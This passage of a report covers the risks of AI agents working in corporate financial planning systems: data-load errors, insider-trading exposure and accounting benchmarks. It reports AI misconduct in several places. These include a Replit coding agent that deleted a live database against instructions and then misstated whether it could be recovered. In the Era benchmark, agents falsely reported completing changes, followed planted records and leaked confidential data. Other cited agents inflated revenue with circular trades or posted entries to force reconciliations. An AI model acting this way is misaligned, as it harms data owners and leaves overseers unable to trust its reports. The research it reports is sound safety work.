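Adding the first two totals counts the manager twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the 900,000 total for everyone else leaves 280,000, which is twice her pay, so she earns 140,000. Each total covers at least five people, and the memberships of any two differ by at least five people. Few employees would think of this combination, but an agent with the membership lists can find it with simple algebra.

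Rounding the two department totals to the nearest 50,000 gives 600,000 and 450,000, which shows only that the manager earns between about 100,000 and 200,000. But finance teams can't reconcile a budget with figures that rough. They could instead give the agent totals for one fixed set of non-overlapping groups, each with at least 20 people. Adding and subtracting totals from the same date then can't reveal one person's salary, but comparing a group's totals before and after someone leaves still can.

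### What the law means for a shared assistant

Unannounced earnings are a standard example of material non-public information, meaning unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important. Most US insider-trading cases rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. An employee violates these by knowingly or recklessly trading on such information in breach of a duty to the employer, or by passing it on for a personal benefit to someone who trades. Giving the information to a relative can count as a personal benefit. Reading it at work isn't a violation.

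An assistant that gives unpublished earnings to the wrong employee gives one more person the means to commit insider trading, though it doesn't cause them to do so. Such access can also be part of an ordinary job. The SEC (2020) accused Laksha Bohra, a manager in Amazon's tax department, of passing results to her husband. She reviewed transactions between Amazon's own companies, and the files she needed also showed revenue and operating expenses worldwide and for each subsidiary. She had access to the finance databases throughout the year.

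On 10 January 2018 an Amazon finance employee opened a spreadsheet with the company's US income statement. Amazon finalised its quarterly figures on 16 January, and over the next few days she opened the global consolidated income statement. On 22 January her husband, Viky Bohra, sold his options that would pay if Amazon's share price fell and bought options that would pay if it rose. The SEC put the family's profit at about $664,000 for that quarter and about $1.4 million over 11 earnings announcements. Bohra admitted a profit of $1,428,264, according to *Relative of Amazon finance employee pleads guilty to insider trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington).

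A permission check would have allowed Bohra to open those files, because she needed them for her work. The Trade Desk's planning director, Jesse Mitchell, received the preliminary results as email attachments, so he didn't need to search a system. The SEC alleges that in February 2025 he paid about $15,600 for options that would gain value if the share price fell, and sold them for about $334,000. The SEC (2026) reported that federal prosecutors had also indicted him. If a company's assistant answers "Are we going to meet guidance?" for anyone with broad read access, many more employees could get the kind of information Mitchell received by email.

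Companies try to limit this risk with blackout periods, during which employees may not trade the company's shares. The Trade Desk's blackout covered all employees, while Amazon's covered Bohra, certain colleagues and their households. A selective blackout depends on the company knowing who can see the results. If an assistant starts giving regional sales managers the group's quarterly revenue, they may not receive a blackout notice, although the general ban on insider trading still applies to them.

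Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", covers what US-listed companies tell outsiders. A company that gives material non-public information to an analyst, or to a shareholder likely to trade on it, must also make it public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not. An employee can trigger the rule by forwarding an internal assistant's answer about earnings to one of these outsiders, but not just by asking the question.

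*SEC charges CFO with violation of Reg FD*, by the law firm Cooley, describes a similar accident that did not involve AI. A chief financial officer was preparing an email about earnings guidance when he received a worse internal forecast. He added "some additional color", which indicated that earnings would be about half the published figure, and sent the email from home without telling anyone at the company. The share price fell 10% on the next trading day, and the company did not make a public filing until near the end of that day. An investor-relations employee could make the same mistake by asking an AI assistant to draft a reply to an analyst, if the assistant uses the latest forecast from the planning system.

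In the EU, Article 18 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires listed companies to keep insider lists. A list identifies each person with access to inside information, the reason for the access, and the date and time it began. A log of questions to an assistant can't replace this list because it omits people who had access but didn't ask. If forty planners can ask about a secret acquisition and only three do, the other thirty-seven may also belong on the list. The list is also harder to maintain if employees share a service account.

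### Don't exported spreadsheets already leak?

Financial data can also leak without an agent, and none of these trading cases required one. Mitchell's figures came by email, and Bohra used databases and shared spreadsheets. In another case, the SEC (2026) charged a man who allegedly traded on information taken from an investment bank employee's laptop. A company that bans agents but still emails its results to dozens of people is still exposed to such leaks. A live connection at least checks permissions at every request, while anyone who receives an exported file can forward it.

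An agent makes sensitive figures easier to find. Bohra knew where to look for the income statement, but an employee with a connected assistant only has to ask. The answer may also look less confidential than the report behind it. People recognise a file named "Q4 preliminary results" as sensitive, but they may paste a sentence saying the company will miss its guidance into a message without much thought. An outside assistant also leaves copies of the data with an AI provider that may never have received the company's spreadsheets.

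Central logging is the clearest improvement over spreadsheets. In *OneStream's SensibleAI Finance Agentic Layer*, the vendor promises an audit trail for every AI request, and Microsoft logs Copilot Chat interactions for audits and legal discovery. Such records can help investigators. In the Amazon case, the SEC could match the files Bohra opened on her work computer with her husband's trades, day by day. A log of prompts would also show what an employee wanted to know.

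The logs help only if employees use company accounts with individual logins. An investigator also needs the logs from both the planning system and the assistant. In the pay example, the planning system would record two totals that the user was allowed to see, and only the assistant's log would show that it disclosed the manager's salary.

A full log of the agent's answers also contains unreleased results, so the company has to restrict who can read it. The company can reduce the risk by deleting the figures from the log after a short period while keeping the user's name, the time and the cells that the agent read. An investigator could still look up the values in the cube if the company keeps a snapshot of the data as it stood on that day.

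## What can go wrong when an agent loads data or runs a rule?

An agent can put wrong figures into a planning system even if nobody attacks it and the software works as designed. It can do this by choosing the wrong load mode or month, or by repeating a request that already went through. People make these mistakes too, and some have asked for help on Oracle's customer forum. But an agent may start the next step within seconds, before anyone has seen the result of the last one.

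### What a load does to existing figures

Suppose company B's March data contains outside sales of 38 from a preliminary file, and other income of 2 that someone typed in by hand. The final file has outside sales of 40 and sales to A of 5, but no row for other income. Oracle's Planning product accepts four load modes, and each gives a different result:

| Mode | Outside sales | Sales to A | Other income |
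|---|---|---|---|
| Before the load | 38 | empty | 2 |
| Replace | 40 | 5 | empty |
| Merge | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| Add | 78 | 5 | 2 |
| Subtract | −2 | −5 | 2 |

Replacing removes outdated figures, but it also deletes the 2. According to Oracle's *Data Load Methods*, this mode in Oracle's consolidation product clears data "whether manually entered or previously loaded" if it has the same scenario, year, period, entity and data source as the new data.

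For Planning, Oracle's documents differ on how much data the mode clears. *Exporting to Target* warns that loading a single month first clears the entire year. *Run Integrations*, which describes the request a program sends to start a load, lists the period among the dimensions that define what the system clears, so the other eleven months should survive. A company should test the mode on a copy of its data before an agent uses it on the real data.

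Merging data can leave old figures in the system. In a post on Oracle's forum, *Data Load not working as expected*, a customer describes loading $10,619 from the ledger for one account. The ledger figure later changed to zero, but the next load left out zero values, so the consolidation system still had $10,619. The customer had expected replace mode to remove the old amount and complained that it worked like a merge.

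The system may also use a different mode from the one requested. In another post, *Export mode for data integration is forced from "Replace" to "Merge"* (2024), a customer requested a load in "Replace" mode and got no error. The "resolved export mode", ADD_DATA, appeared only in the log, and the customer didn't know how the system had chosen it. An agent that checks only whether the job succeeded would miss the change.

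Duplicate rows within a file are a separate problem, because a load may keep only the last row or add the rows together. According to *Which Export Mode to use in Data Exchange Integration* (2025), a customer's file had two rows for the same cell, 100 and 50. The customer's older system kept the last row, 50, but the cloud version loaded 150 in both replace and merge mode. Oracle's *Load Example* describes a setting in one of its products that adds up rows within the file. If a file lists sales as 50, then 25, then "no data", the product normally keeps the last row and leaves the cell blank. With the setting on, the cell contains 75.

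Some companies split a load into several steps. In Workday's planning product, the first step can erase the old data, and the later steps only add data. If an agent runs the erasing step last, it deletes what the others loaded. Workday strongly recommends combining the sources into one load. In June 2025 it also began moving customers from a method that deletes everything before each upload to a replace mode. Workday's *Automatic Transition to Replace Mode for Planning Data Loaders* explains that the new mode updates changed values, adds new ones and removes data missing from the import. An incomplete file can therefore still delete good figures.

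### How one change spreads

A load file lists the cells it will fill, but an agent clearing or copying data specifies a region of the cube, and any dimension it leaves out can make that region larger. Oracle's *Clearing Data* says that users of the consolidation product must choose a scenario, year, period and entity, among other things, but may leave out the account. The system then includes every lowest-level account. If an agent tried to clear B's March travel costs without naming the account, it would also clear B's March revenue from the same data source.

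Oracle limits this operation to Service Administrators with write access, and it doesn't work on locked entities. But companies sometimes give agents administrator logins for month-end work. Oracle's *Manage Jobs* lists clearing a cube, running rules and importing data among the jobs that a program can start. A connector with a general "run a job" tool could offer all three.

An agent copying data can overwrite the wrong data if it swaps the source and the destination. Suppose a finance team wants to copy its latest forecast into a scenario called Board Forecast. If the agent reverses the two names, the board's old forecast overwrites the team's new one. Oracle's *Managing Data* says a copy includes transactions between group companies and can go to any destination that isn't locked.

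Running an allocation rule a second time changes the result if the rule adds to existing values instead of overwriting them. In the earlier example, head office shares costs of 12 between A and B by headcount, giving A 8 and B 4. A second run leaves 8 and 4 if the rule overwrites, but 16 and 8 if it adds. Similarly, a rule that raises a budget by 3% turns 100 into 103 on the first run and 106.09 on the second. An agent can't tell from a rule's name whether a second run is harmless.

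When someone changes B's March data, Oracle's software marks B and the parent companies above it as "Impacted", meaning their figures should change at the next consolidation. Oracle's *Impacting, Enumerating a Consolidation, and Consolidating Data* explains that April gets the same status because its opening balances depend on March. A consolidation started from an impacted April also processes impacted earlier months of the same year, so an agent asked to consolidate April may also change March's group result.

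Consolidating one company can also change a sister company's data. Oracle's *Creating Consolidation Rules With Partner Elimination in Financial Consolidation and Close* shows how to build rules that do this. An agent may also affect a company's consolidated result without changing that company's figures. Oracle's *Calculation Status* lists new exchange rates and changed consolidation percentages among the changes that can require recalculation.

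### A file loaded twice

The group from the earlier example should report consolidated revenue of 100 for March. A's revenue of 60 is already in the system, and B's March cells are empty. An agent has to load B's file, which contains outside sales of 40 and sales to A of 5. It chooses add mode, which gives the right result as long as it loads the file only once.

1. The agent sends the request. The system starts a job and adds 40 and 5 to B's empty cells.
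2. The connection times out before the reply arrives, so the agent sees an error and no job number.
3. The agent sends the same request again. The system treats it as a new load and adds another 40 and 5.
4. The second job succeeds, and the agent runs the consolidation.

B now has outside sales of 80 and sales to A of 10, so its revenue is 90. The consolidation removes the 10, and the group reports

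60 + 90 − 10 = 140.

The agent's retry was a reasonable guess, because after a timeout it can't tell whether its request never arrived or only the reply was lost. Retrying is right if the request never arrived, but it doubles the data if the request did arrive.

To find out, the agent would have to look up the first job, but Oracle's *Retrieve Job Status* requires the job number, which was in the lost reply. A customer asked on the forum, in *Is there a REST API in Oracle EPM Planning*, whether a program could check a job by its name instead. Mamadjanov lists timeouts as a network problem and tells users to verify that they can reach the system's address, but not to check whether the job had started. His connector can't load files, but retrying a rule that adds to existing values could do the same damage.

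The unofficial Anaplan server has a tool that lists the past tasks for each import, so an agent can check them before trying an import again. It may need to, because the server waits up to five minutes for an import, and a slower one could look as if it had failed. Glama also mentions retry logic in the part of the server that sends requests to Anaplan, but doesn't say which requests are retried. If they include requests to start an import, the server could run the same import twice without the model deciding to.

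In replace or merge mode, the second load would normally have left B's revenue at 45. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Oracle's integration request for ordinary loads into its consolidation product lists merge and replace modes but no add mode, which prevents the simplest version of this mistake. However, the product's file loader still has a "With Database" option that adds to existing values.

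A retry can also duplicate data before it reaches the cube. Oracle's request has a separate setting for the staging table, and the "Append" option adds the file's rows to those already there, so a repeated request could put every row in the table twice. If the system then adds up duplicate rows, as the forum customer found with a single file, B's revenue could reach 90 even in merge mode.

### Why the accounts still balance

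Double-entry bookkeeping records every sale as a credit and an equal debit. B's file contains a credit of 45 in revenue and a debit of 45 in cash or customer debts. Loading the file twice produces 90 on each side, so the difference is still zero. If the file also contains B's costs, they double too, and B's profit margin looks normal.

The eliminations balance too. Oracle's *Intercompany Eliminations* explains that each one reverses the original amount and makes an equal, offsetting entry in a "plug" account. The software reverses B's 10 of sales to A and puts 10 in the plug account. It then reverses A's 5 of purchases from B and, if the company uses one plug account for both, puts 5 on the opposite side of that account. This leaves a difference of 5 in the plug account, but total debits still equal total credits.

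The remaining 5 is a clue, but an accountant could misread it. Perficient describes a company that has recorded two shipments to a sister company, which has received and recorded only one. The software eliminates both companies' balances and leaves the difference in the plug account. The double load produces the same pattern, with B recording sales of 10 and A recording purchases of 5. The accountant could reasonably conclude that a delivery was in transit at month-end, and never discover the extra 40 in outside sales.

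Another agent might even remove the intercompany difference that hints at the mistake. An Oracle data sheet (2026) describes an Intercompany Agent that "resolves routine disputes within policy autonomously". If the company's policy treats a difference of 5 as routine, the agent could settle it before anyone asks where it came from. If B had sold nothing to A in March, there would be no difference to investigate. In either case, comparing B's revenue with the 45 in its ledger would reveal the mistake.

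### Wrong month, scenario, sign or currency

A correct file can also end up in the wrong month. Oracle's load request can name the period directly or refer to a substitution variable, which the system reads when the load runs. Suppose B's March file is late, and the agent has already changed the current-month variable to April. A load that uses the variable then puts B's 45 into April. March's consolidated revenue is 60, and April includes sales that belong to March.

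The effect of the next load depends on the load mode. If B earns 50 in April and the load adds this to the existing data, April shows 95. If the load replaces the existing data, April shows the correct 50, but the misplaced figures are gone and March is still missing B's sales. The second error may be harder to notice because April looks correct.

The agent can also load an old file. The file name is optional in Oracle's request, and if the agent leaves it out, the system uses the name stored in the load rule, which could still be February's file. The figures would look believable because B did have those sales, a month earlier.

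If an agent loads March's actual results into the budget scenario, they are missing from the actuals scenario. In replace mode, the load also deletes B's March budget, which the finance team can't reload from the ledger.

The meaning of a minus sign depends on how the company has set up its accounts. Oracle's *Modifying Seeded Account Attributes in Financial Consolidation and Close* describes how administrators can change account settings to load negative values as normal balances for selected account types. A figure of −45 can therefore mean ordinary revenue in one application and negative revenue in another. If an agent loads B's file with every sign reversed, consolidated revenue is 60 − 45 + 5 = 20. The debits and credits still add up to zero because they have only swapped places.

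Currency mistakes can pass the same test. Suppose B kept its books in euros, the parent used dollars, and one euro was worth $1.20. B's revenue of €45 should become $54. If the agent loads figures already converted to dollars, but the system treats them as euros, the system converts them again and reports $64.80.

### Steps in the wrong order

In *Submitted Translate balances job before uploading GL Historical rates*, a forum user describes running a currency translation before loading the historical exchange rates. The system used the period-end rate for the owners' equity accounts, although the business wanted historical rates. By the time the user asked for help, the translated balances had gone to the consolidation ledger. A person made this mistake in a general ledger system, but an agent could just as easily run planning steps in the wrong order.

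The result of an allocation also depends on when it runs. If a new headcount file gives A and B 15 people each, they should each receive 6 of the 12 in head office costs. An agent that runs the allocation before loading the file still gives 8 to A and 4 to B. The total is 12 either way, so checking it doesn't reveal the mistake.

An agent can follow the right list of steps and still get the order wrong, because it may mistake a running job for a finished one. For one type of load, Oracle lets the caller either wait for the result or get an immediate reply, which usually arrives while the load is still running. If the agent takes that reply as confirmation and starts the consolidation, B's data may be missing or incomplete. Waiting for the result doesn't guarantee that the load succeeded, because the system also replies when a load has failed or ended with a warning.

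A model could also misread the job status codes in Oracle's planning system. The code is 0 for success, 1 for an error and −1 for a job in progress. Programmers often use −1 to report a failure, so a model that relies on this convention could mistake a running job for a failed one and start it again. If the job adds data, running it again would load the data twice. Oracle's *Updates to the GET Job Status REST API* describes an enhancement that returns more detailed statuses, which should make failed jobs easier to diagnose.

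### Does a deterministic engine make agents safe?

Anaplan answers doubts about AI in planning by pointing out that its own software does the arithmetic. Its *Agentic Enterprise* argues that a language model on its own may give a different answer each time. Anaplan's calculation engine is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result, and the company says this "guarantees accurate, auditable, repeatable answers". In March, Anaplan (2026) had claimed only that such an engine would "promote" accurate calculations. In June, Anaplan (2026) announced agents that "run operations", starting with a set for finance planned for October.

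The argument is right about arithmetic. A language model that adds up thousands of cells itself may leave one out, and it would be hard to tell which. An engine applies a stored formula that people can inspect and test.

In the double-load example, however, the engine calculates 140 correctly from the figures it has. It also returns 140 to everyone who asks, which could make the number look more trustworthy. An auditor could trace it back to B's revenue of 90 and two successful loads. Anaplan's guarantee covers the calculation, but the agent uses a language model to choose the rule, the inputs and the order. Only tests can show how often those choices are wrong.

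Planning software prevents some bad choices. Period locks block changes to finished months, and Oracle's *Error When Consolidating In Financial Consolidation & Close Cloud Service (FCCS)* (2022) documents an error that blocks a consolidation until the prior year has been consolidated. Software can enforce that order because later results depend on earlier ones. Blocking two identical loads in add mode is harder, since a company may have a good reason to add the same amount twice.

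Oracle's data sheet instead relies on human review. It says the AI shows the drivers, data and rule behind a variance so that a controller, the person responsible for the accounts, can approve or override it. This is a better safeguard than the engine alone, because a controller can also question the agent's choices.

But the explanation relies on the same cube as the wrong result. In the example, the AI might explain that group revenue is 40 too high because B's revenue is twice the expected amount. That would be a useful warning in a group with two subsidiaries, but in a group with two hundred, an extra 40 might be too small for the system to flag.

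### What can be undone, and at what cost?

The double load is fairly easy to fix once someone has found it. The finance team can load B's file again in replace mode, or load it once in subtract mode if the system offers that. Like adding, subtracting can go wrong if the load times out and is retried, which would take B's revenue from 90 to 0. After either fix, the team has to run the consolidation again, because the group total stays at 140 until it does.

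Other changes take more work:

- **Cleared data.** Figures that someone typed in by hand need a backup or another copy. If the agent cleared posted journals, which are manual accounting entries, Oracle's consolidation product reverses their effect but keeps the journals, so someone has to post them again.
- **A rule run on the wrong scenario.** Running it again on the right one fills in the missing result but leaves the damage in the first. If the rule overwrote B's budget, restoring the whole application from last night's backup would bring the budget back but remove everything colleagues entered this morning.
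- **The current month.** An administrator can change it back in seconds. Any load or rule that used the wrong month in between needs its own correction.
- **Deleted files.** Glama describes deleting a file from an Anaplan model as irreversible, so the company needs its own copy.

Correcting the cube doesn't correct every copy of its figures. Oracle advertises that its system connects tax calculations directly to consolidation data and produces board reports as part of the close. If the agent loads B's file twice in the morning and someone notices in the afternoon, the wrong revenue may already be in the tax calculations and the board reports. The team can refresh a live report, but not a PDF a director has downloaded or a forecast a planner has built on an exported spreadsheet. The team needs a record of who read or exported the figures in those hours, and someone has to contact them.

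The harm also depends on whether the agent describes the damage correctly. In a well-known software development case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit, which provides tools for writing and running software. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, with records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no further changes.

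The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore the database, but it worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases. Lemkin's case can't show how often agents damage planning data, but a finance team could face the same problem if it relied on an agent to report what the agent had deleted and whether a backup existed.

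## How reliable are current agents at finance work?

In tests of month-end accounting, the best current agents get most of the details right but rarely finish a whole task without a mistake. Some also report doing work they did not do. No public test appears to cover agents loading data and running business rules in a real planning system, so the evidence comes from related work such as bookkeeping, data analysis and customer support.

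### Month-end accounting

The most detailed evidence comes from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test that Mercor, which sells training data and evaluations for AI, built with the finance software company Ramp. The test uses ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end. The agent gets a short request and has to find the evidence among spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting records. It can also post entries in a simplified accounting program. Experts split each correct answer into about 14 yes-or-no criteria, and a language model marks the agent's answer against them. The model's marks matched those of human experts 97% of the time.

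In November 2026, the leading models on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page were Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which met 71.5% of the criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon (70.7%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (70.4%). Each score has a margin of error of almost five points either way, so the differences are too small to rank the three. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still "fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try".

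In the July paper, Benchek and colleagues gave nine older models eight attempts at each of 160 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced, met the highest share of the criteria, 56.4%. No model fully solved more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, or more than 2.6% in all eight. Mercor has since cut the test to 100 tasks, so the rise from 56.4% to 71.5% may partly reflect the different selection.

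One published example shows how an agent can miss a mistake when the totals agree. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded the costs it paid on behalf of clients. The agent found a zero balance in both the firm's own record and its general ledger, and it corrected the labels on $2,950 of transactions. But it missed $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees that the firm had wrongly recorded as an expense. It treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed adjusting, although the balance was zero because the fees were in the wrong account.

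Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models, and none came from misusing a tool. Most often, the model found the right documents and then reasoned wrongly from them. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. If agents fail the same way in planning systems, most of their mistakes will be valid requests with the wrong scenario or month, and the software will accept them.

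These scores probably understate how well agents would do on an average day's work, because the researchers chose tasks that three earlier models had done badly on. The test also leaves out consolidation and work with several companies or currencies, which make up much of what a planning system does at month-end.

People may not do better on such tasks. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor gave simplified versions of four tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton cautions that the accountants couldn't ask colleagues for help or draw on knowledge of the company, and that one overlooked number could ruin a score.

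The perfect score on the simplified tasks suggests that agents do much better when the request is well defined. Mercor (2026) also found that clearer instructions raised scores in its test of banking, law and consulting work. But in that test, GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent of the top models, solved only 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts. A finance team should therefore expect better results from "load B's March file into Actual in replace mode" than from "get March ready", but it can't assume that an agent that succeeds in March will succeed again in April.

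### Tests by accounting software vendors

DualEntry and Digits, which both sell accounting software, reached different conclusions about AI models. *AI Accounting Benchmark* (Chun, 2026), by DualEntry's finance chief, reports a test of 19 models on 101 tasks, including journal entries, bank reconciliations and month-end accruals. The test marked each answer right or wrong, and the models had no connection to a financial system. GPT-5.4 came first with 77.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 66.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 leads a later DualEntry table, *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, with 79.2%. Newer models have replaced all three.

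Some of DualEntry's scores are hard to explain. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6%, far below the 61.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. GLM-5's score rose from 65.3% in March to 72.3% in the later table. Something other than accounting skill, perhaps the format of the answers, may have affected the results.

Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* covers a single task, choosing the right account for each of 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Five models beat the outsourced accountants who did the same work. The best model scored 81%, or 87% with extra tools and instructions, while Digits' own product scored 97.8%.

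Each vendor's conclusion helps it sell software. DualEntry argues that models need the kind of controls its system provides, and Digits argues that its product beats the models. But the results don't contradict each other, because DualEntry didn't report a human score and Digits tested only classification. At 81% accuracy, about 380 of the 2,000 transactions would still be in the wrong account. If those transactions reached a planning system, total costs could be right while travel, rent and advertising were all wrong.

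Real company files are messier than most test questions. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 172 workflows built from the spreadsheets and emails of the energy company Enron and several financial institutions. The workflows include budgeting and involve 1,710 spreadsheets with 27 million cells. Human graders passed only 38.4% of GPT 5.1 Pro's attempts, which took an average of 16.8 minutes each. Newer models have since replaced GPT 5.1 Pro and the others tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so these results don't show how reliable current agents are.

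### Analysis and forecasts

Planning teams also use agents to explain results and produce forecasts. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York and stores its records in the format of an Oracle ERP system, with 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. Agents search these tables and submit forecasts, reports or decisions, which a program grades against what happened in the simulation.

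Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 14 models available in September 2026, but it solved only 34.8% of the 210 tasks. It averaged 90 points out of 100 on the finance tasks and 35 on forecasting, where no model reached 40. The models were also too confident. Their ranges were supposed to have an 80% chance of containing the true value, but across all models they contained it only 44.8% of the time. If a finance team used such ranges for its best-case and worst-case scenarios, actual results would fall outside them far more often than the team expected.

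In one task, agents had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from the annual budget for courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's statistics were careful, but it optimised the wrong thing by cutting the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work. The company paid bonuses to avoid the higher pay it had to offer when couriers were scarce, so GPT-6 Astra's plan would have lost $86,281. Cutting every bonus by the same percentage would have saved about $400,000, and Claude Opus 5.5 found a plan that would have saved $3.09 million.

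Real systems may be even harder for agents, because the researchers left out obsolete tables and conflicting figures, which their ERP consultants called the biggest difference from their customers' systems.

### What agents do when a request goes wrong

Accuracy scores don't show what an agent does when a system refuses a change or a record contains something false. In October 2026, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues tested this on Era, a product that simulates a company, including its employees, customers, contracts and support tickets (*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, 2026). The simulated systems all draw on one set of company data, so a customer's records match in the sales and support systems (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, 2026). The test used ten systems, including Salesforce for sales, Zendesk for customer support and Slack for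 chat, but no planning system.

The researchers placed a gateway between the agent and these systems. It let the agent read everything, blocked every change and recorded what the agent tried to do. In most tasks the gateway reported that nothing had changed, but in a few it replied as if the change had worked. Because the data never changed, a program could calculate the correct answers in advance.

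Each of the 41 tasks contained something that could lead an agent to misbehave. In some, the researchers had planted a false record. For example, a customer claimed in a support ticket comment that the company had already approved a 20% credit, but the staff's own record showed that it hadn't. The researchers also included a version in which the staff had approved the credit, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. Code flagged suspicious runs, and a person read each one to decide whether it contained a violation.

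The researchers ran 19 models three times on each task. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation:

| Violation | Runs | Models, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about an action or a record | 290 | 19 |
| Followed a planted record | 266 | 19 |
| Sent sensitive data to the wrong people | 249 | 18 |
| Made a promise that no record supported | 93 | 19 |
| Acted against a stated policy | 13 | 5 |
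| Refused a proper request | 7 | 4 |

**False reports of completion.** Typically, the gateway refused a change and the model then told a customer or colleague that it had made it. In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and inform the clinic. In 10 of 57 runs, the model told the clinic the record was up to date, although the gateway had refused the correction. An agent that did this at month-end might report that it had loaded B's March data when a period lock had stopped the load.

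**Leaked confidential fields.** One task involved a customer's question about its account and an internal score of how likely the customer was to leave. Twelve models gave the customer the score in at least one of three runs, and seven did so in all three. Some other models told the customer that no such score existed, which was also a violation.

**Reliance on planted text.** In another task, Slack messages falsely said that someone had reopened a support ticket, but Zendesk still listed it as solved. Sixteen models reported the ticket as open in 47 of 57 runs. False information planted in documents and internal pages misled the models almost as often. A finance agent could make the same mistake if a chat message said that a subsidiary's figures were final but the planning system showed otherwise.

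Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Amazon's Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest violation rates, between 22% and 24%. Kimi K3 had the highest, at 55%. Despite its low violation rate, Nova Pro completed the task correctly in only 30 of 122 runs, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra.

Good conduct in one kind of work didn't carry over to another either. GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders, but 12 in 36 runs on confidential fields and planted documents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 violations in the refund and order runs and 3 in the other 36. A company therefore can't infer how an agent will behave in its planning system from how it behaves in customer support.

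The 40% figure doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because every task contained a trap, and seven of them recreated failures from earlier runs. Most of the instructions said nothing about who could receive which data, and nobody reviewed the agent's actions beforehand. The researchers also added a grading rule after seeing their first results, and it raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22%.

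Results for Claude Fable 5.1 varied widely with the choice of tasks. It had violations in 38% of its runs on Era, but the research firm Signal65 found that it completed 276 of 280 general business jobs. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released a successor to GPT-6 Astra, so the Era results don't cover the newest models.

Performance targets can also lead agents to misbehave. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), researchers at Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA had six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades that would inflate revenue or profit without any real business activity. The trades needed a partner, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. A planning agent told to "get the forecast back to target" could try something similar, with no other agent there to refuse.

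### Why 99% per step isn't enough

A month-end close has many steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the result wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing 40 steps without a mistake is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

About one close in three would contain an error, or four a year. Mamadjanov's sequence has only six steps and would finish without a mistake 94% of the time. If each step were as reliable as Claude Fable 5.1's jobs in the Signal65 test, at 98.6%, a 40-step close would have a 56% chance of finishing without an error.

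Checks can improve these figures considerably. Suppose a check after each step catches 90% of mistakes and someone corrects them before the next step. With 99% success per step, only one step in a thousand then leaves an error behind:

| Success per step | 40 steps without checks | 40 steps with checks that catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 82% |
| 99% | 67% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 99.6% |

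At 99% accuracy per step, the checks reduce the number of closes with an error from four a year to about one every two years. But real mistakes are often related. An agent that misreads the month at the start may repeat the mistake in ten later steps. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer closes, with many in each.

The checks also have to catch the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. Testing whether debits equal credits, for example, would miss a file loaded twice. Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly stops 2% of correct steps, it will interrupt more than half of all 40-step closes at least once.

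Agents don't necessarily benefit from having access to a check. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, had agents look for planted errors in the tax filings of 30 invented Brazilian companies. The agents could call a fixed set of rules that found many of the errors, but in about 40% of runs they used up their 60 tool calls without reporting anything.

The researchers priced missed errors by the expected fines and false alarms by the time spent on them. The better agent's mistakes cost an average of 12,331 reais per audit, compared with 9,140 for the rules alone. Combining the agent's findings with those of the rules reduced the cost to 5,073. These results are only exploratory, because the agents could open a file that revealed the types of errors. In a later experiment, a stronger set of rules beat every agent, costing 108 reais on clean documents compared with 5,699 for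 the best agent. For known types of errors, a company may gain more from better fixed checks than from a better model.

Fixed software also helps with totals. *FinBalance* (2026) describes cases where a model writes the right journal entries but adds them up incorrectly, producing a wrong balance sheet. A ledger program applying the same entries gets the right balance. This supports Anaplan's argument for leaving the arithmetic to a calculation engine.

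Mistakes can also carry over from one month to the next. In July 2025, the New York research team Penrose Labs published AccountingBench, which tested whether models could close a real business's books each month for a year, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*. The best models did well in the early months, but their errors grew over the year, and some made entries just to force reconciliations to agree. A reconciliation is therefore a weak check if the agent can remove the difference by posting a new entry.

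Newer models have replaced the ones Penrose tested. Since then, researchers have measured accounting work across more companies and kinds of task, and Mercor's test also measures consistency over repeated attempts. But that test starts every task from a snapshot of a company at one month-end, so it can't show whether current agents' errors still grow over a year.

### The missing test of planning systems

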